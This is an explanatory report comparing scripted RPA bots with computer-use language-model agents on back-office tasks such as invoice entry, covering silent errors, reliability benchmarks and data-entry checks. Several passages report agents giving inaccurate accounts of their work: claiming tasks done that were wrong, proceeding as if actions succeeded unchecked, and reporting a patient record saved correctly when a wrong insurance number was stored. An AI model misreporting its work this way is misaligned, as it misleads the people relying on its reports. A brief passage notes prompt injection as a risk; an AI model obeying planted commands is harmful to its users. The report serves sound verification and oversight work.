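# Verification and reconciliation lessons from robotic process automation

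## What back-office robots did and how their work could go wrong

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out a fixed, scripted sequence of steps through the screens people use. Each program, called a bot, opens windows, fills in boxes and presses buttons as a clerk would, mostly to move records from one system to another. *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), a follow-up audit by the Office of Inspector General at the US General Services Administration (GSA), lists copying data, filling in forms and signing into applications as typical tasks. According to *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020), RPA is usually used in accounting, billing and customer service.

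Each unit of work, such as one invoice to be entered, is called a work item. It usually goes into a system of record, the system whose entry counts as official. For invoices, that is the ledger, where a company keeps its accounts. If the amount in the ledger is wrong, the company will probably pay the wrong amount, even if the invoice was right.

People were part of the design from early on. The literature review *Robotic Process Automation* (2020) quotes a 2017 definition from the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, in which the software delivers its result "with human exception management". This means that a person deals with the items the bot could not finish, but the definition does not cover who deals with items the bot completed incorrectly.

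### Why firms automated through the screen

An application programming interface (API) lets one program pass data directly to another, without using a screen. It is the tidier way to connect two systems, but many old systems do not have one. *A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language* (2023) notes that even where direct integration is possible in theory, it usually costs too much or runs into licensing problems. A bot needs only the login and screen that a clerk uses. Van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, in *Robotic Process Automation*, call this approach "outside-in" because it leaves the underlying systems unchanged.

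They attribute the demand for robotic process automation to how office work is distributed. A few common types of case make up most of the volume and justify a proper engineering project. Many of the rarer types are also repetitive but too infrequent to justify one. Firms had relied on people to handle the rarer cases by retyping data from one system into another, and bots were cheap enough to take over some of that work.

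*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how the mobile operator compared RPA with its existing workflow system in 2010. A pilot using software from the British vendor Blue Prism automated SIM swaps (moving a customer's number to a new SIM card) and the crediting of accounts. Another team used the workflow system to automate SIM swaps and a similar process. One project took two weeks and the other three. The company projected that ten processes run by bots would pay for themselves in ten months, against up to three years for the workflow system, because the bots needed only reassigned back-office staff while the workflow system needed software developers. Blue Prism sponsored the research. In 2023 the GSA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had no evidence for the savings it claimed from bots.

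Programs were operating other programs through their screens long before the name RPA existed. In the 1980s, investment banks wrote programs that read prices from Reuters screens designed for people, a technique called screen scraping. Packt's *How it all started* traces RPA to software-testing tools of the 1990s and 2000s that recorded a tester's clicks and played them back. The early recorders were fragile. A Blue Prism director told Lacity and colleagues that if anybody touched the screen while a scraper was running, it "fell in a heap". Later tools identified a button or field as an element of the program's interface instead of by its position on the screen. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) treats this improvement as the step from scraping to RPA.

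Alastair Bathgate and David Moss founded Blue Prism in 2001 to write bespoke software for financial operations such as debt recovery, and the company coined the term "robotic process automation" (RPA) in 2012, according to the trade outlet Future of Sourcing. RPA reached the mainstream around 2015. Some people in the field had heard the same promise in the mid-1990s, when "straight-through processing" was supposed to run financial transactions with no human involvement. Van der Aalst and colleagues recall that it turned out to suit only a few processes.

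Automating work without changing the old systems could also leave their faults unfixed. The American Accounting Association's *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* summarises a study in which accounting professionals, when interviewed, described firms using bots as a "Band-Aid" over faults in those systems.

### One invoice, step by step

A computer-use agent is a language model that reads the screen and chooses clicks and keystrokes to reach a stated goal, without steps written out in advance. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a loop in which a program passes the goal to the model and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a given point, or a short batch of actions. The program carries them out and returns the results, including a new screenshot when the model requests one. The loop repeats until the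 model stops requesting actions.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), summarising earlier comparisons, reports that language-model agents adapt better than bots to changing pages but may cost more to run at scale. Firms can use both. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established automation platforms now include ready-made blocks that call these agents.

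Suppose an invoice for £1,284.50 arrives from Harlow Paper, an invented supplier. It belongs under the cost code for office supplies. A cost code is the label that assigns an expense to a budget.

The bot starts by taking the work item from a queue. Blue Prism's *Work queues* explains that the queue locks the item so that no other bot can pick it up, and that the item carries its own data, in this case the supplier, amount, date and code. If those values are already in named fields, the bot has nothing to interpret. A computer-use agent can take the same item, but it can also start from a picture of the invoice and work out which of several figures is the total. This saves the firm some preparation, but the agent may choose the wrong figure. Bots that read characters off a screen can make similar mistakes. A misread decimal point can turn £1,284.50 into £128,450, and ISACA's *Key Considerations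 for Robotic Process Automation*, written for auditors, singles out this kind of error as having potentially grave consequences.

A bot usually logs in with its own user name and password. Telefónica O2's pilot bot did, and it worked so fast that the fraud and security team went looking for an intruder. A developer can also put credentials in an agent's instructions, but Anthropic warns that logging in makes prompt injection more dangerous. In prompt injection, the model follows commands planted in a web page or image as if they came from its user. A scripted bot has no comparable weakness, because it does not treat the text on a page as instructions.

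The bot finds the amount field using a selector, a stored description of that field. The agent looks at the screenshot and picks a point in pixels. Screen scrapers also used coordinates, but the agent can work them out again from each new screenshot, so it will often find the field even if it has moved. It might also find the wrong field, such as "net amount" when the firm wanted "gross amount", and carry on.

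A bot and an agent type values into a form differently. The bot copies the stored value character by character, so a correct value in the work item goes into the form unchanged. The agent's model generates the text it types. It will usually reproduce a value such as £1,284.50 exactly, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this.

After the bot presses "submit", its script waits for a confirmation message before moving on, if the builder included that step. An agent typically takes a screenshot to see what happened, though Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after every step and check whether the step worked. This helps when a form fails to submit, but much less when the form goes through with the wrong supplier on it, because the screen will look normal.

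Finally, the bot records a status for the work item and takes the next one. An agent has no such status unless a developer adds one. In Anthropic's simplified example, the loop ends when the model stops requesting actions, which a comment in the code labels "task complete", or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In both cases the loop returns the conversation so far, and the firm's own software has to inspect it to determine whether the job was finished or abandoned.

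### Four results and one status

Processing the Harlow Paper invoice can end in four ways. The ledger may have one correct entry for it. The bot may have stopped with an error and left the invoice for someone else. The ledger may have an entry with a wrong value. Or the invoice may be missing from the ledger or entered twice.

A bot can create duplicates and gaps without misreading anything. If the program freezes after the ledger accepts an invoice but before the confirmation appears, the bot records a failure, tries again, and posts the invoice a second time. Sometimes the script runs as written and the fault is in the rules. When Telefónica O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that each wanted one phone. The bot shipped every order, and the company had to add what its head of back-office services, Wayne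 Butterfield, called "common sense" rules.

The status "completed" shows only that an item didn't stop with an error, not which of the other three results occurred. This is because the process that does the work also sets the status. In software from UiPath, another large RPA vendor, that process marks each item "Successful" or "Failed". In Packt's *Setting the transaction item status*, a UiPath textbook's invoice bot marks an item successful whenever the routine that enters the invoice details returns "true". The status therefore records that the script reached a certain point. If a builder adds checks before that point, the status also reflects what those checks test, but nothing beyond them.

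A training exercise from the publisher O'Reilly shows this by accident. The learner builds a bot that handles orders in a coffee shop. The step for making the drink is only a placeholder note that reads "Make and serve the drink". The next step marks every order complete, even though no drink has been made.

A silent error is a wrong, missing or duplicate record that raised no alarm. The vendors' tools do little to reveal silent errors because they direct attention to failures. Blue Prism's *Queue management* describes completed items as ones that "require no further attention". UiPath's software lets a firm assign a reviewer to a work item only if the item has failed or been abandoned, so the firm can't assign one to an invoice that was posted to the wrong supplier but marked successful.

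An agent's report that a task is done is, if anything, weaker evidence than a bot's. A bot's success status at least means that a known series of steps ran without raising an error, while an agent may have taken a different route through the screens each time.

How much these errors matter depends on what each one costs and how fast they accumulate. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a large company where a wrongly processed invoice cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to its head of revenue operations. The company kept two full-time employees watching a single invoice bot and inspecting its output. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) warned of the risk that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before the agency noticed.

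Companies can easily stop looking for missing records. Telefónica O2 once had people verify that orders had gone out. The company dropped the check because the order process was 99.99 percent accurate and Butterfield saw no point in going through hundreds of thousands of orders to find perhaps one that hadn't gone out. He may well have been right about the cost, but at 99.99 percent accuracy, 100,000 orders contain about ten bad ones.

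### An invented day of 1,000 invoices

In this invented example, a company's bot receives 1,000 invoices a day. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of how often real bots fail. Some invoices become business exceptions, which the bot cannot complete because their data are missing, invalid or against a rule. Others become application exceptions, which fail for a technical reason, such as a frozen program, and may succeed on a retry.

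| Stage | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 |
| Completed at the first attempt | 935 |
| Business exceptions | 30 |
| Application exceptions | 35 |
| Application exceptions completed on retry | 15 |
| Reported complete at the end of the day | 950 |
| Passed to people | 50 |

The 50 invoices that go to people are the 30 business exceptions and the 20 application exceptions that never succeeded. Whoever runs the bot sees a 95 percent completion rate and a list of those 50 invoices to work through.

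Among the 950 reported complete, six are silent errors:

- one has the wrong amount;
- one is under the wrong supplier;
- one has the wrong cost code;
- two were posted twice;
- one was never posted.

That leaves 944 correct. The other six are about 0.6 percent of the invoices reported complete, and at that daily rate there would be 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. None of the six is on the list of 50. The ledger doesn't look obviously wrong either. The two duplicates add two entries and the missing invoice removes one, so the 950 invoices produce 951 entries.

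## How often bots and agents fail, and in what way

The invented bot above completed 95 percent of its invoices, but success rates vary widely among real bots. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) reports data on 12 bots in live use, ten at banks and two working with staff attendance systems. Individual bots successfully processed from 5 to 100 percent of their work items.

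### Twelve bots in live use

Seven of the bots succeeded on more than 90 percent of their items, and the other five on 82, 69, 57, 19 and 5 percent. Eight ran on Blue Prism and four on UiPath, and the data covered about 90 to 1,650 items per bot. A confidentiality agreement kept Průcha from describing the work in detail, so it isn't clear whether the weakest bots had bad scripts, bad input or unreliable underlying systems.

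These figures show how badly a bot can perform, but they are a poor guide to how often a typical bot fails, because Průcha studied only twelve bots and did not choose them at random. Two were benchmarks, long-running bots that developers had tuned repeatedly over more than two years. The others were newly launched, and live systems can cause failures that did not occur in development. The benchmark results are also inconsistent with Průcha's description of both bots as working perfectly, since the paper reports a success rate of 100 percent for one and 5 percent for the other.

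"Success" may not mean a correct record. Průcha used the time each item took and does not describe checking finished records against their sources, so errors that raised no alert would probably count as successes.

### Processing time as a warning sign

Once a company has more than a hundred bots, nobody can monitor them all. Průcha wanted a number that would identify the bots with problems. A bot follows the same steps every time, so it should take about the same time on each item. If its times vary widely, it may be running into bad input, unusual cases such as a payment in a foreign currency, or a slow system.

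A bot that needs five minutes per item will naturally vary by more seconds than one that needs ten seconds, so the spread in seconds is no use for comparing bots. The coefficient of variation corrects for this by dividing the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) by the average. Times of 10, 20 and 30 seconds give 0.41, and so do times of 100, 200 and 300 seconds. For one steady bot, Průcha prints sample times of 213, 215, 210, 214 and 211 seconds, which give a coefficient below 0.01. Sample times of 208, 199, 203, 496 and 488 seconds from another bot give 0.44.

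Průcha tried several measures of this kind. The best was the coefficient of mean deviation, which resembles the coefficient of variation but averages distances from the mean without squaring them, so a few extreme values count for less. Its correlation with the success rate was −0.91, where −1 would mean that success fell in a perfect straight line as spread rose. The published figures give about −0.75 for the coefficient of variation. Part of the −0.91 correlation comes from the bot with 5 percent success, which also had by far the most erratic times. Without that bot, the correlation is about −0.83, which is still strong for 11 bots.

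The measure is less useful as an alarm than the correlation suggests. The bot that never failed scored 0.24, while one that failed on 18 percent of its items scored 0.21, so a cut-off low enough to flag the failing bot would also flag the one that never failed. Occasional slow items were a weak sign of failure. One bot succeeded 99 percent of the time even though 18 percent of its items took unusually long or short times. Průcha points out that slow infrastructure can delay a bot without making it fail.

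Timing is also nearly useless for catching silent errors, because a bot takes as long to post the Harlow Paper invoice to the wrong supplier as to the right one. A firm can hope to use timing to catch only bots that keep freezing, waiting or stopping early.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the coefficient of variation to language-model agents. They run the same task several times, calculate the coefficient for time, cost and number of calls to outside services, and average the results. They convert the average, *v*, into a score of e^(−*v*), so identical runs score 1 and an average of 0.5 scores about 0.61. This measurement differs slightly from Průcha's, because his bots processed different items rather than repeating one task. An agent can also take a longer route through the screens and still finish correctly, so an unusually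 slow run is probably weaker evidence of trouble than it would be for a bot.

### UiPath against Claude on three exercises

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared a bot built in UiPath with Anthropic's computer-use tool running the model Claude Sonnet 4. They used three practice exercises from the RPA Challenge website:

- copying staff details from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move after every round;
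- watching a fictional share price and reporting when it falls below $70;
- taking details of four invoices from a web page and from pictures of the invoices, and writing them to a file.

| Task | Bot: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Bot: average time | Agent: average time | Bot: time to build | Agent: time to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 139.8 s | – | 40 min | – |
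| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 53.9 s | 109.8 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 202.8 s | 240 min | 15 min |

The agent had only one try at the web form because its software froze partway through and refreshing the session erased its progress. It had found the moved fields without difficulty until then. The researchers had also cut the invoice task to a single page of four invoices to fit the agent's limits, but it still sometimes opened the office suite LibreOffice for no apparent reason, which usually made the run fail.

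The bot was clearly faster. It also succeeded in all ten of its invoice runs, compared with six of ten for the agent, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the two were equally reliable and the four failures were distributed among the 20 runs by chance, all four would be the agent's about 4.3 percent of the time, and all four would be the bot's just as often. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used, adds these probabilities to give a p-value of 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the share-price task, the p-value was 1 because there was only one failure, which had to be either the bot's or the agent's.

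The difference was not statistically significant because there were too few runs, so the result is not evidence that the bot and the agent are equally reliable. One more failed invoice run by the agent would have lowered the p-value to about 0.03. With 20 runs each and the same proportions, it would have been about 0.003.

The agent's advantage was shorter preparation, since writing a prompt for the invoice task took about 15 minutes and building the bot took about four hours. Those figures probably overstate the gap, because one developer built each bot only once and spent about two of the four hours learning to use character-recognition software and correcting a formatting mistake. Each invoice run cost about $0.28 in model fees, or 7 cents an invoice, and Průcha and colleagues suggest that an agent could make sense for small jobs that run rarely. Their calculation doesn't include the cost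 of finding and redoing the four runs in ten that failed.

### Two rounds of patient reports

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* compares a scripted bot with a computer-use agent on a real task. A breast specialist in Brazil had been downloading her patients' mammogram and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website by hand. The researchers built both systems to do this for 69 patients, then ran them again a week later on the same patients. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Each system had to download the reports from 2024 and 2025 and leave everything else, including similarly named letters prepared before surgery.

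| Both rounds together | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised reports downloaded | 142 | 137 |
| Authorised reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Documents downloaded by mistake | 5 | 11 |
| Documents correctly left alone | 309 | 303 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Average time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

At those speeds the bot gets through 69 patients in under 20 minutes, and the agent needs about four hours.

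The agent missed five of the 71 reports in the first round and none in the second, a week later. The published changes in precision (the share of downloads that were correct) also imply that it downloaded seven documents by mistake in the first round and four in the second. The bot made two such mistakes in one round and three in the other. The website's layout did not change between the rounds, and the researchers leave the cause of the agent's improvement to future work.

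The paper nevertheless gives both systems a "complete download rate" of 100 percent, defined as the share of registered patients for whom the system collected every expected exam. The agent's first round cannot have reached 100 percent, because each of the five missing cancer-screening reports belonged to a registered patient. Anyone who read only the completion rate would have no reason to look for those reports. The researchers also rely on this rate to conclude that the bot and the agent are equally reliable and differ mainly in time and cost.

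The researchers traced the bot's five mistakes to how its script handled frames, which are separate documents displayed inside a web page. The script picked the largest frame, which was not always the one with the report, or tried to read a frame that was still loading. The researchers corrected the rule and did not see the fault again in later tests. They offer only a possible explanation for the agent's 11 mistakes, which is that the model interprets the reports differently from run to run.

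That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the researchers had deliberately taken much of this decision away from the model. Fixed code, which the bot also used, filtered exams by date and keyword. They instructed the agent in the prompt not to extract reports itself but to open each one and call a download tool, also fixed code, that searched the text for signs that the document was a surgical letter. A history file, the same one the bot used, recorded the patient, exam name and date of every download to prevent duplicates. After each patient, the agent had to return its results in a set format that a program could check.

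This division of work seems sensible, because finding a patient on an untidy website calls for some flexibility, while deciding whether a date falls in 2024 or 2025 does not. Fixed code can reject a document that the agent has opened, but it can't recover one that the agent never opened unless something else supplies a list of what should be there. The agent's scores also reflect the combined performance of a language model and a good deal of conventional software. A model that had to filter and remember its own downloads might well have done worse.

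### Errors that repeat and errors that move

A bot with a faulty rule makes the same mistake on every item the rule applies to, as Telefónica O2's bot did with the duplicate iPhone orders. An agent may get an item wrong on one run and right on the next.

The mammogram study fits this contrast only roughly. Its bot's mistakes came from one identifiable fault, and one correction fixed them, but the bot made two mistakes in one round and three in the other, so it did not behave identically in both. A fault that depends on whether a frame has finished loading will occur intermittently as the website's speed varies.

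The evidence of variable failure is much broader for agents. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. It solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent all ten times, so on roughly four tasks in ten it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

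An agent's pass rate can stay the same between runs even when the tasks it passes change. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of a screen, such as menus and date pickers. In it, the small model GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 percent of 278 tasks on both its first and second runs, but the result changed on 17.3 percent of the tasks, or about 48. Around 24 went from pass to fail, and around 24 went from fail to pass.

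Part of the variation comes from language models normally choosing among likely words with some randomness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned this randomness off in three smaller models. Two became more reliable and one became less so, and each model still solved fewer tasks in all three of its runs than it did in an average single run. They also tested larger models with cosmetic changes to the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did noticeably worse. Even with its randomness off, an agent can respond differently to small screen changes that a human would hardly notice.

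Vague instructions were another cause. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to specify what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 percent. A bot's builder has to define success while writing the script, but it is easy to give an agent a task without doing so, and the model may then interpret the task differently from one run to the next.

Agents' failures are only partly random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 70 percent of the OSWorld tasks on an average run, and 61 percent of them three times in a row. With the same 70 percent chance on every task, it would have solved only about 34 percent three times in a row, so its failures must have clustered on certain tasks, much as a bot's do. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business software, reports both patterns in one expense-reimbursement task. A Qwen model scored 0.80 out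 of 1 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three runs.

The difference affects how a firm finds and repairs mistakes. Suppose that Harlow Paper prints the net total where other suppliers print the gross. A bot that reads the total from that position will enter the wrong amount for every Harlow invoice, possibly for months. But once somebody notices one error, the firm knows where all the others are and can correct the script. An agent might read most Harlow invoices properly and get one in 20 wrong. That does far less damage, but finding one bad invoice gives the firm little help in finding the others, and nobody can be sure that a reworded prompt has fixed the problem. Because an agent can get the same kind of invoice right one time and wrong the next, a firm also learns less from one successful test of an agent than from one of a bot.

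### What newer agents get wrong

The agents in both head-to-head comparisons used models well behind those of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a budget model even in its own generation. The newer tests described here show how much agents have improved, but they do not include a scripted bot, so whether one would still beat the agents is unknown from these tests.

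Agents have improved a lot on short tasks. Human testers scored about 72 percent on OSWorld, and according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best agents had passed 85 percent on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, by July 2026. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports 88.6 percent for its own agent.

Agents can fail much more often on long tasks. OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 professional workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists one model, Qwen-CUA-Max, at 87.6 percent on the short tasks and 21.2 percent on these long workflows, which rises to 53.3 percent with credit for partly finished work. The partial-credit score may be more worrying for office records, because a half-finished workflow can leave a record in one system but not in the other.

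Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested current models on 300 tasks across desktop computers, phones and the web. Their software judged each run by inspecting the files and records left at the end. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 68.5 percent of tasks, compared with 77.3 percent for people. A year earlier, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025), in *UI-CUBE*, found that agents completed only 9 to 19 percent of complex business workflows. The two sets of tasks differ, and Cristescu and colleagues work for UiPath, which sells bots, but agents have probably improved.

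Newer models still vary from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five agents repeat 50 professional tasks five times each. Depending on the agent, results for 18 to 46 percent of the tasks varied between pass, partial and fail. They also tested Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks done through typed commands instead of screens. It passed 43 tasks on its first recorded run, but its results on 21 of those varied across the five runs.

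Few benchmarks separate silent errors from failures that somebody would notice. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) did so with 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them from accounting offices, dental practices and clinics. After each run, the benchmark's software compared the agent's report with the state of the files and databases. Each agent attempted each task once with instructions written by experts.

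| Agent | Reported done, correct | Reported done, wrong | Not completed, nothing damaged | Not completed, unwanted changes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 reported 25 tasks done, but three of them (12 percent) were wrong. Kimi K2.5 reported 20 done, and eight were wrong. GPT-5.4 damaged nothing, but it completed only one task. Each agent ran each task only once, so small differences between them mean little, and these models too are some way behind Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks are also more varied than a queue of invoices, so 12 percent is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for the 950 invoices in the invented day.

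In one of the dental tasks, an agent had to add a new patient. It reported success and returned a plausible-looking record with the patient's personal and insurance details. The insurance number should have been 1234567890, but the number in the database was 4212505.

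## Checks made while data are being entered

Five of the six silent errors in the invented day got into the ledger because nothing stopped them at entry. The sixth, the invoice that never posted, can only be found by comparing whole systems afterwards. Entry checks take little effort and stop many errors, but most test whether a value is plausible, and wrong values are often plausible.

### Format, range and arithmetic rules

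A format rule rejects a value of the wrong kind, such as letters in a date. A range rule rejects a value outside set limits. If the limit for Harlow Paper is £10,000, the rule will catch a misread decimal point that turns £1,284.50 into £128,450, but it will miss swapped digits that turn the same amount into £1,248.50, because that is still under the limit.

In tests by Reintjes and colleagues, a dental agent saved a wrong insurance number that had seven digits instead of ten. A format rule might have prevented this, since a field that required ten digits would have rejected the number.

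Rules can also compare fields, for example by checking that net plus tax equals gross. The Harlow invoice shows £1,070.42 net, £214.08 tax and £1,284.50 gross, so the check fails if the reader gets one of the three wrong. It doesn't detect an invoice entered under the wrong supplier, because the amounts still add up.

Range rules find real mistakes. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compares them with random re-checks of questionnaires. The re-checks found one wrong age among 800 entries, and the range filter found 11 among 416. A filter on age at marriage was not statistically significantly better than random checking and raised many false alarms.

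*Organizational aspects and implementation of data systems in large-scale epidemiological studies* reports that making clerks resolve each flagged problem on the spot slows data entry considerably, so the researchers' sites run the checks on batches of forms instead. If a form rejects an agent's entry, the agent could change the value until the form accepts it, which would turn a visible failure into a silent error. Stopping the work item when a rule fails is probably safer than letting the agent try again.

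Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested format, range and arithmetic rules on values that language models had extracted from invoices and order forms. The rules added little to the other checks because most of the wrong values were well-formed, as happens when a model picks a real figure from an invoice but not the right one.

### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the rest of a number, so that most typing slips make the number invalid. Most credit cards use a method devised by the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn. Suppose Harlow Paper's supplier number is 58214 before the check digit:

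1. Starting with the last digit, double every second one. The 4, 2 and 5 become 8, 4 and 10.
2. Where doubling gives two digits, add them together, so 10 becomes 1.
3. Add the results to the digits left alone: 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 8 = 22.
4. Choose the digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. Here it is 8, and the full number is 582148.

If a clerk types 582748, Luhn's method gives a total of 36, and if the clerk types 528148, it gives 27. The form rejects both numbers because neither total is a multiple of ten. The method catches every single wrong digit and every swap of neighbouring digits except 09 and 90, which give the same total. A number typed at random has a one in ten chance of passing. International bank account numbers use two check digits and a test based on division by 97, which reduces that chance to about one in 97.

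A check digit cannot catch a valid number that belongs to someone else. If a clerk enters another supplier's number, it still passes the check. Luhn designed his check digit to catch human typing slips, but an agent may be more likely to copy the wrong number whole. Amounts, dates and cost codes usually have no check digit.

### Looking values up in master data

Master data are a firm's standing lists, such as its approved suppliers and open cost codes. A lookup against these lists rejects any entry that isn't on them, such as a cost code the firm closed last year. It accepts a wrong entry if that entry is on the list, so the misplaced supplier and the wrong cost code in the invented day could both have passed.

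Checking two fields together is stricter than checking each one alone. The form can compare the bank account printed on the invoice with the one on file for the chosen supplier, which would catch most invoices entered under the wrong supplier. It can also search the ledger for the same supplier and invoice number before posting. This catches ordinary duplicates, but not those where the invoice number was misread the second time.

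### Confidence thresholds on scanned text

Software that reads scanned text can give each value a confidence score, and the firm sends values that score below a threshold to a person. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, used this kind of software on patient questionnaires. It referred 20 percent of handwritten numbers to a person, but no more than about 2 percent of answers in any of the other questionnaire groups, which mostly used tick boxes. A threshold catches a smudged digit but misses a net total that the software has read as the gross if the figure is clearly printed.

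Language models can also generate a confidence score for each value, but these scores are poor at separating correct values from wrong ones. Researchers measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jin and colleagues, who work at the Singapore bank OCBC, got between 0.55 and 0.74 from two models. Kumar's *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports 0.69 for the scores generated by the older GPT-4o, and 0.71 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Asking a model to check the values afterwards does not work much better. In *VERDICT* (2026), a model's yes-or-no judgement of extracted values was right for 69.1 percent of fields, against a base rate of 60.0 percent.

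Jin and colleagues calculated what share of fields a firm could approve without review while keeping errors among them to 10 percent. Using the models' own confidence scores, the firm could approve at most 7 percent of fields. The researchers then trained a scoring program on other clues, including the sharpness of the image, where on the page the field usually appears, and whether a second model gave the same value. This raised the share to between 49 and 72 percent.

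An error rate of one in ten approved fields is still far too high for a ledger. With a 5 percent error limit, the share of fields approved on real invoices fell to 28 percent. The two models were fairly small and read only about half the fields on those invoices correctly, so stronger models should do better. Kumar's scoring program was 99.1 percent accurate in its top confidence band, but the whole test set had only 267 fields, so one or two more errors would have changed that figure noticeably.

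### Reading the saved record back

After submission, the bot or agent can reopen the record and compare the saved values with the ones it was supposed to enter. This catches values that were not saved. *ComponentBench* includes controls where a choice takes effect only after the user presses "Apply", "Save" or "OK", though the screen may show the new value before then. The comparison does not catch a value that was already wrong in the work item. If the work item wrongly lists £1,248.50 and the bot enters that amount in the ledger, the check will pass.

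Checking an entry on the screen where it was typed is less reliable than reading the stored record. The screen may still show what was typed rather than the saved value, and it may round or cut off what the database holds. It usually shows one record at a time, so a duplicate or an accidental change to another record won't appear. An agent that mistook the "net amount" box for "gross amount" will probably make the same mistake when it looks again.

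Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LiveUIBench*, tested applications that agents create and run for a user. In some extra tasks, they separately fetched the saved record by its identifier. They point out that a message acknowledging a change shows only that the interface responded. If a value remains after the application is closed and reopened, it has been stored, but it may be wrong.

How much of the record the check covers also matters. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a check on GitHub, a site where programmers track faults in software. After each change, the system sends a fresh request and compares five fields, such as the title and status. A match in those fields does not rule out changes elsewhere. Reintjes and colleagues compared copies of the dental database from before and after each run and accepted only the intended differences, so they could also catch an unwanted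 change in another patient's record.

Reading the stored record directly may be difficult if the old system has no API. The bot could use a read-only database login or a nightly export. If neither is available, it can open a different screen, such as the ledger's list of all entries for that supplier, which would at least show a duplicate.

### Double entry by two people

In double entry, two people type the same document separately and software compares the results. This can catch a plausible wrong value, because the second person is unlikely to make the same slip. Offices were already doing this with punched cards. One operator punched a document onto cards, and another retyped it on a machine called a verifier, which stopped whenever a keystroke did not match the holes.

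Clinical trials carried double entry over to databases. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines where two data entry officers typed the forms of every enrolled child into two separate databases. The organisers reviewed the practice after a year because errors were very minor. They found that error rates had taken six or seven months to settle and were high on some forms, including reports of serious adverse events, and they kept double entry.

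The usual alternative is visual checking, in which someone types the data once and then checks it by eye against the paper. It does badly in experiments. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to double entry, visual checking or single entry, and each typed 30 data sheets. Visual checking produced about 30 times as many errors as double entry (2,958 percent more) and was not significantly better than single entry. In their poster *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011) reported that visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data.

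Paulsen and colleagues found eight errors with single entry and one with double entry in 21,608 tick-box fields. They looked at the original form only where single entry, double entry and the scanner disagreed, so a mistake common to all three would have counted as correct.

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled published error rates from medical studies up to 2008 and found a much smaller gap, with errors in 0.29 percent of fields for single entry and 0.14 percent for double entry. Only eight of the 93 papers they reviewed had a comparison group, so the teams using double entry may have had easier forms or differed in other ways. The experiments are better evidence that double entry works, but it is less clear how much it helps in an ordinary office, because the experiments tested students typing unfamiliar data sheets,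 not experienced clerks.

The same review gives an error rate of 6.57 percent for picking values out of patients' medical records, more than 20 times the rate for typing from a completed form. An agent working from an image of an invoice also has to pick out some values, and typing a value twice would not reveal that the agent had picked the wrong one.

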